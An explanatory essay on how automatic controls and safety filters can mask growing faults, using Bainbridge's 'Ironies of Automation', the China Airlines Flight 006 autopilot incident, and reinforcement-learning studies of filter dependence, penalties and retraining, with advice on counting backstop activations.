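This problem is older than learned controllers. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller counteracts the fault's effects, so nobody sees a trend until the fault has grown too large to control.

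Suppose a house needs 3 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 °C, and its heat pump can supply 10. The thermostat runs the pump 30% of the time. If a leak halves the pump's output, the thermostat runs it 60% of the time, and the house stays at 20 °C. The temperature starts to fall only when the output drops below 3 kilowatts, after the pump has lost 70% of its capacity. A record of the pump's running time would reveal the leak much earlier.

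Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in the variables they control. She advised against designing systems to decline gradually, because that makes faults harder to notice, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A system with a backstop can follow this advice by alerting its operators even as it softens the failure for its users. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, connects her warning about gradual decline with what software engineers now call gray failure, in which a component is faulty but the usual health checks don't show it.

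A person watching the system is not an adequate substitute for an alarm. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, an autopilot hid a growing problem on a China Airlines Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet toward Los Angeles with 274 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three at about 10:11 and stopped producing thrust about a minute and a half later.

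The stronger thrust on the left side pushed the aircraft into a right turn and roll. The autopilot counteracted this by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved surfaces on the wings. It had no control over the rudder, which pilots are supposed to use to correct for a lost engine. The flight recorder shows the autopilot reaching its limit:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
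|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

Until about 10:14, the wings stayed nearly level and the heading changed by only about 4°. The crew knew that the engine had failed and the aircraft was slowing down. But the captain was not holding the wheel or including it in his usual instrument check, so he didn't notice that the autopilot had almost reached the limit of its correction.

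At 10:14:50, the captain disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within four seconds the wheel returned to center, which removed the remaining correction. He became disoriented, and the recorder shows the wheel turning as far as 59° to the right, which would have made the roll worse. The aircraft rolled all the way over and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. It came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet, and the captain regained control at about 9,500. The descent tore large pieces off the tail and seriously injured two people.

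The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but masking was only part of the cause. For about 50 seconds before the captain took over, his attitude indicator would have shown the aircraft banking to the right while he was concentrating on the airspeed. The NTSB said the probable cause was his preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

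An alarm on the control wheel, set to sound at 15°, could have helped by giving the captain at least 100 seconds' warning before he disengaged the autopilot. The autopilot was neither a learned controller nor a backstop, but a backstop can hide a fault in the same way, by correcting for it until it can correct no further. The flight also shows the danger of a late handover, since the aircraft was already in a 64° bank when the captain took control.

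### Credit for someone else's correction

Masking can begin before anyone deploys the learned controller. If a safety filter corrects an action during reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the corrected action:

recorded reward = reward(state, filter(state, proposal))

For example, when the chemical tank described earlier is 91% full, its filter allows an inflow of at most 3 percentage points a minute. The controller could propose 3, 5 or 50, and the filter would send 3 each time. All three proposals therefore earn the same reward, so training doesn't steer the controller toward the safe one. If an engineer later removed the filter, a proposal of 5 would make the tank overflow.

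One apparent solution is to record the corrected action as if the controller had chosen it. The controller then trains on good examples but never learns that its own proposal was bad. Another solution is to record the original proposal and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In experiments comparing the two methods, the penalty has generally worked better.

### Agents that need their filter

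In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. They repeated each setup with ten random seeds and tested the controllers with the safety filter on and off. They counted a controller as dependent on the filter if its performance dropped sharply without it.

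They concluded that agents "sometimes" become dependent. The pendulum agents in one comparison succeeded every time with or without the filter. The docking results, for the same learning algorithm and type of filter, were much less consistent:

| Docking task | Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | Filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
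| Three dimensions | Filter only | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |

Whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed, even within one setup. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not reliably prevent it.

In the two-dimensional task, a different type of filter masked how heavily some agents relied on it. With this filter on, agents trained without a penalty docked successfully 85% of the time, and those trained with one 88% of the time. But the filter intervened 242 times per run for the first group and 1.1 times for the second, or about 69% and 0.15% of all steps, given the average length of their runs. An operator who saw only the success rates would think the two groups were about equally good.

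The filter was mostly stopping the spacecraft from approaching too fast. When the researchers turned it off, agents trained with the filter but without a penalty still docked 83% of the time, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Testing an agent without its filter can therefore miss a problem if the test counts only completed tasks. The filter did not cause the speeding, since agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the limits on most steps when flown without one.

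The agents given credit for the filter's corrections did worst in this comparison. They never docked successfully, and the filter intervened on almost every step.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found an even sharper contrast. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter limited how fast it could approach an obstacle, with a lower limit at shorter distances. The researchers tested each trained agent in 1,000 random environments:

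| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or safety penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter on, the agent trained with only a filter looked almost as good as the best one. Without it, that agent did worse than one that had never had a filter. The never-filtered agent probably did better because it hit obstacles during training and lost points for it, while the filter kept the other agent from hitting them.

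The penalty depended partly on the size of the correction. Before weighting, this part was

penalty = 1 − exp(−(correction / 0.5)²)

A correction of 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the penalty, one of 0.5 adds 0.63, and a very large one adds almost 1. This discourages slight oversteps only weakly but strongly discourages proposals that need major changes. A second part of the penalty grows with how far the proposal breaks the approach limit.

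Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to work without a filter after training, and they showed a humanoid robot avoiding obstacles and climbing stairs without one. This is useful when noisy sensors or limited computing power make a filter impractical. But in the simulated test, keeping the filter reduced failures from 7.3% to 1%, so it still helped a well-trained agent. The paper gives no range of results across repeated training runs, which matters because random seeds had a large effect in the docking experiments.

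### Does dependence matter if the filter stays?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can train behind a filter without losing eventual performance, provided that the same filter stays in place afterward. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest region in which safety is still possible. Such a filter leaves every safe strategy available, so the best filtered agent does as well as the best safe agent. In simulated tests, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and did at least as well as unfiltered ones by the end.

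Two 2026 papers also treat the filter as a permanent part of the controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* describes using the same filter in training and deployment as "critical", because the agent learns to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* leaves safety out of the agent's reward and evaluates the agent and filter together.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a system designed to send few control commands. When the researchers disabled a filter and its penalty, the interval between commands fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They removed both together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

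The filter's purpose determines whether dependence on it is a problem. Few people would object to a heating planner that can't work without a thermostat. But if the filter is supposed to be a second layer of protection, an agent that constantly relies on it leaves the system with only one. Suppose the filter is out of order in 1% of runs. An agent that needs it in one run out of 100 will be in danger in one run out of 10,000, while an agent that needs it in every run will be in danger in one out of 100. Both agents would get almost the same results in tests of the combined system until the filter broke.

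The proof also assumes that neither the environment nor the filter changes. If a machine's brakes wear out, the filter may start allowing actions that are no longer safe. An agent that the filter has always stopped at the limit may be less likely to have learned to keep some distance from it than an agent trained with a penalty.

### Retraining after a handover

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses handovers to find and correct the learned controller's mistakes. As in an ordinary Simplex system, a verified backup takes over when the neural network proposes an action from which the backup might not recover. Here, the network continues to run in shadow mode, proposing actions without carrying them out.

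At each step, the system simulates what the network's proposal would have done and records the result, with a large penalty if the proposal was dangerous. It retrains the network on these records while the backup is in control. It returns control to the network once the machine is far enough from danger, or once a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another handover soon.

Phan and colleagues first used a simulated pendulum to compare two ways of training a network. One replaced each dangerous proposal with the backup's action and trained the network on that action. The other kept the dangerous proposal and penalized it. In 1,000 tests, every run of the first network ended with a dangerous proposal, after an average of about 15 of a possible 500 steps, while the second network made no dangerous proposals. The pattern held for two learning algorithms and is consistent with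 the poor results of the docking agents that got credit for the filter's corrections.

They then tested retraining on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The system started from 10,000 random positions, and the backup had to take over in 456 of the runs. This gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers tested it by itself from the same 1,000 starting positions at several stages:

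| Retraining updates | Runs needing a handover | Runs out of time | Runs reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These updates helped more than 3 million additional samples of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations where the network was making mistakes. But the improvement was uneven, and more runs timed out after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than at the start. An operator who stopped retraining early could therefore have ended up with a safer but slower rover.

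In a simulated artificial pancreas, retraining worked even better. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which then made dangerous proposals in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it made none. Fixing the learned controller was especially valuable here because the backup only switched off the insulin pump, which would be a poor way to run the pancreas for long.

These tests don't show how well retraining works under novel conditions. The rover's obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the simulator had an accurate model of how the rover would respond to each command. If a real rover's brakes had worn out, the handover rule and the retraining simulator might both still use the old stopping distance, in which case retraining would not correct the mistake.

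### Keeping a record of activations

The docking experiment directly supports counting activations, because agents with almost equal success rates differed in how often the backstop intervened. For an autoscaler, the count could be of surges in which the reactive rule ordered more servers than the forecast did. The size of each correction is also useful, since a backstop may have to make larger corrections even if it acts no more often than before.

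Backstop activations are easy to count, but the count alone doesn't show whether the forecast is getting worse. If the number of traffic surges doubles from 20 to 40 in December, a forecast that still misses 30% of them will cause 12 activations instead of 6. The operator should therefore track activations per surge. An unusually low count also deserves attention. With 20 surges a month and a 30% miss rate, the chance of no activations is less than one in 1,000, so a count of zero probably means that the forecast has improved or the trigger has stopped working.

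Investigating activations takes more effort, and it doesn't always find the fault. On two flights in the week before the Flight 006 accident, crews recorded a loss of thrust in the same engine. Mechanics inspected it after the first and replaced several parts after the second, and it then ran normally on the ground. Tests after the accident found wear in the fuel control, which was supplying too little fuel when the engine sped up. The crews on the earlier flights had restarted the engine at lower altitudes and continued safely, which could have made the problem seem less urgent.

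### Scoring the learned part by itself

A forecast is easy to score separately from its backstop. The system stores each forecast before the backstop acts and later compares it with actual demand. In the autoscaling example, this would show the miss rate rising from 30% to 60% even if users noticed nothing. It mainly requires storage and some care in measuring demand, because a server may not count the requests it turns away.

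An action is harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened without the correction. The operator can simulate the proposal, as Phan and colleagues did, or test the controller in a simulator with the backstop off. There is good evidence for these tests, since agents that had looked successful with the filter on showed weaknesses when it was turned off. But a simulator costs money to build and may not include the conditions that cause trouble in the real system.

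Running a controller in shadow mode avoids that risk to the real system but uses extra computing power. It also gives an incomplete picture, because the backup's actions determine which situations the controller encounters. Suppose a learned driver repeatedly proposes steering slightly too far left. In shadow mode, the backup keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each proposal looks like a small error. If the learned driver were in control, the errors could add up until the car left the road. Shadow testing doesn't have this problem with forecasts that don't affect demand, so it is more informative for them than for controllers.

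### Limits and rehearsals

An operator can also limit how many times the backstop may activate before the learned controller is switched off until someone investigates. According to Phan and colleagues, the original Simplex system in effect had a limit of one, because the main controller stayed off after its first dangerous proposal until a person turned it back on.

A limit that low prevents masking but gives up the learned controller's benefits after a single mistake. For the autoscaler with 20 surges a month, a looser limit might remove the forecast after more than 10 activations in any month. If surges are independent, a forecast that misses 30% of them would exceed this limit in about 1.7% of months, or once every five years. One that misses 60% would exceed it in about 76% of months, so the operator would probably find out within two months. This calculation supports the idea of a limit,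 but it isn't evidence from a working system. Removing the forecast makes sense only if the reactive rule can handle surges alone. If it can't, an urgent alert would be better.

Rehearsing handovers is supported more by practical experience than by measured results. Bainbridge recommended that plant operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practice in a simulator, because people lose skills they don't use. Unused code can also stop working, which is why an AWS engineer recommended running both the main method and the fallback continuously. Practice takes time away from normal operation, and people can't simulate faults they haven't thought of.

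A rehearsal also has to resemble the handover that will occur. On 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training, the captain of Flight 006 had shown that he could handle an engine failure. But his airline's simulator program, like those of major US airlines, did not include recovery from unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank, and he had not practiced taking over after the autopilot had reached the limit of its control.

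It is less clear whether staying in manual control helps people notice a fault. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand. However, a review of failure-detection research by MITRE, a US research organization, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. They took longer to detect a failure when they were controlling the affected axis by hand, and the only failures they missed completely were on axes under manual control. Manual practice may prepare a pilot to take over, but the pilot still needs an alarm that shows when to do so.
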